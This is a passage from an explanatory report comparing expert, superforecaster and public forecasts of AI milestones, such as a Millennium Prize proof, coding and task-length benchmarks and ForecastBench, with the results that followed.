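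| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Experts 20%, other groups similar | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
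| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | Statistical tie in July 2026 |

Murphy and colleagues asked experts about the best score on FrontierMath's first three tiers, excluding the harder Tier 4. The best score when they wrote the question was 19%. A quarter of the experts expected 60% or less by the end of 2030, and 23% expected at least 90%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4. That doesn't formally answer LEAP's question, but a system that solves nearly all the hardest problems should be able to solve most of the easier ones. The 23% who expected at least 90% were almost certainly closest.

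The programming result deserves more caution. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was reached almost as soon as the survey ended, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents this as evidence that experts underestimate progress. But a reader pointed out that the score came from solving five of 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved only one, though together they had solved three different problems. The improvement was real, but on such a small test a few problems can make a forecast look right or wrong. The quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts had expected at least 60% by 2030, much more than the median expert.

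AI progress on long software tasks overtook some forecasts before the survey collecting them had ended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public from April 20 to May 11. At the start, the best published result was for tasks of 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. That passed the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and came close to the expert and superforecaster medians, with more than seven months left in the year. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

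The ForecastBench question has the least certain outcome, because LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters and AI has only statistically tied with them. Even so, a straight-line projection of past improvement did better than any of the panel's groups. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used that projection to estimate that AI would match superforecasters in about a year, around late 2026.

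Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, disputes what the milestone means. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes LEAP participants who predicted an early date but thought the test favored AI. The test uses human forecasts from 2024, includes many questions that reward looking up data, and gives AI developers repeated attempts, so one system could eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but these criticisms are fair. They also show how a panel's median can hide disagreement, since two people may expect the same test result in the same year and disagree completely about whether it matters.

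### The experts who expected a mathematical breakthrough

The Millennium Prize question is the closest LEAP has come to testing whether a minority knew more. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by each of three dates (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

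| Date | Median expert | Lowest quarter of experts | Highest quarter of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | | |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% or less | 50% or more |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% or less | 81% or more |

The superforecasters, the public and every type of expert gave broadly similar answers, so the useful disagreement was within each group. An organizer who followed the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts would have forecast at least 50% for 2030.

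Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved with AI, the 20% forecast for 2030 looks far too low. The formal answer for 2027 depends on whether LEAP waits for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, to make an award. Several respondents noted that the institute waits at least two years after publication. In that case, a proof from November 2026 comes too late for 2027 but could still count for 2030. If the proof itself is enough, both answers are "yes". The question also requires a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI.

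The optimists' written reasons suggest that most of their evidence was public, and so available to the majority too. They cited AI's Olympiad gold medals, rising FrontierMath scores and computers' ability to check proofs. Many also cited a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem. Respondents identified it as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Their strongest specific clue was therefore about a different problem from the Riemann hypothesis.

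Skeptics often relied on the historical record. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution by the end of 2030 would be about 19%. The experts' median forecast was 20%, about what someone would get by ignoring AI's recent progress and assuming that AI would play some part in any solution. Skeptics also argued that solving one of these problems takes new ideas, unlike an Olympiad problem, which needs only known techniques.

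The optimists seem to have given more weight to public evidence, and the outcome supports them. That makes them better judges on this question, but not an informed minority in the sense of having evidence that others lacked, so asking who had private information would probably not have identified them.

Weighting by past accuracy might have made the forecast worse. Murphy and colleagues had earlier accuracy scores for some members of the public. On questions about particular uses of AI, including the Millennium Prize question, the less accurate people tended to predict faster progress. The correlations were all weak, so weighting by accuracy would have moved the Millennium Prize forecast only slightly, but away from the outcome. Extremizing would have moved it further away, since a factor of 2.5 turns the experts' 20% into 3%.

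### Superforecasters move towards the experts

LEAP panelists have also changed their minds as events unfolded. In the first and eighth surveys, about nine months apart, they forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

| Average expected level | First survey | Eighth survey |
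|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, because the superforecasters changed their forecasts more than the experts did. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction was slightly lower after months of argument. The two results are only loosely comparable, since the questions and many of the participants differed, and the levels measure impact, which could be good or bad. Still, the superforecasters seem more willing to change their forecasts when they can see results than when they hear arguments.

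By the eighth LEAP survey, the superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. LEAP defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms strong professionals at most non-physical work for a reasonable cost. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the median expert expected the agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. A rule from 2022 that raised superforecasters' forecasts to correct for their caution may therefore no longer be needed.

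The next large set of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.
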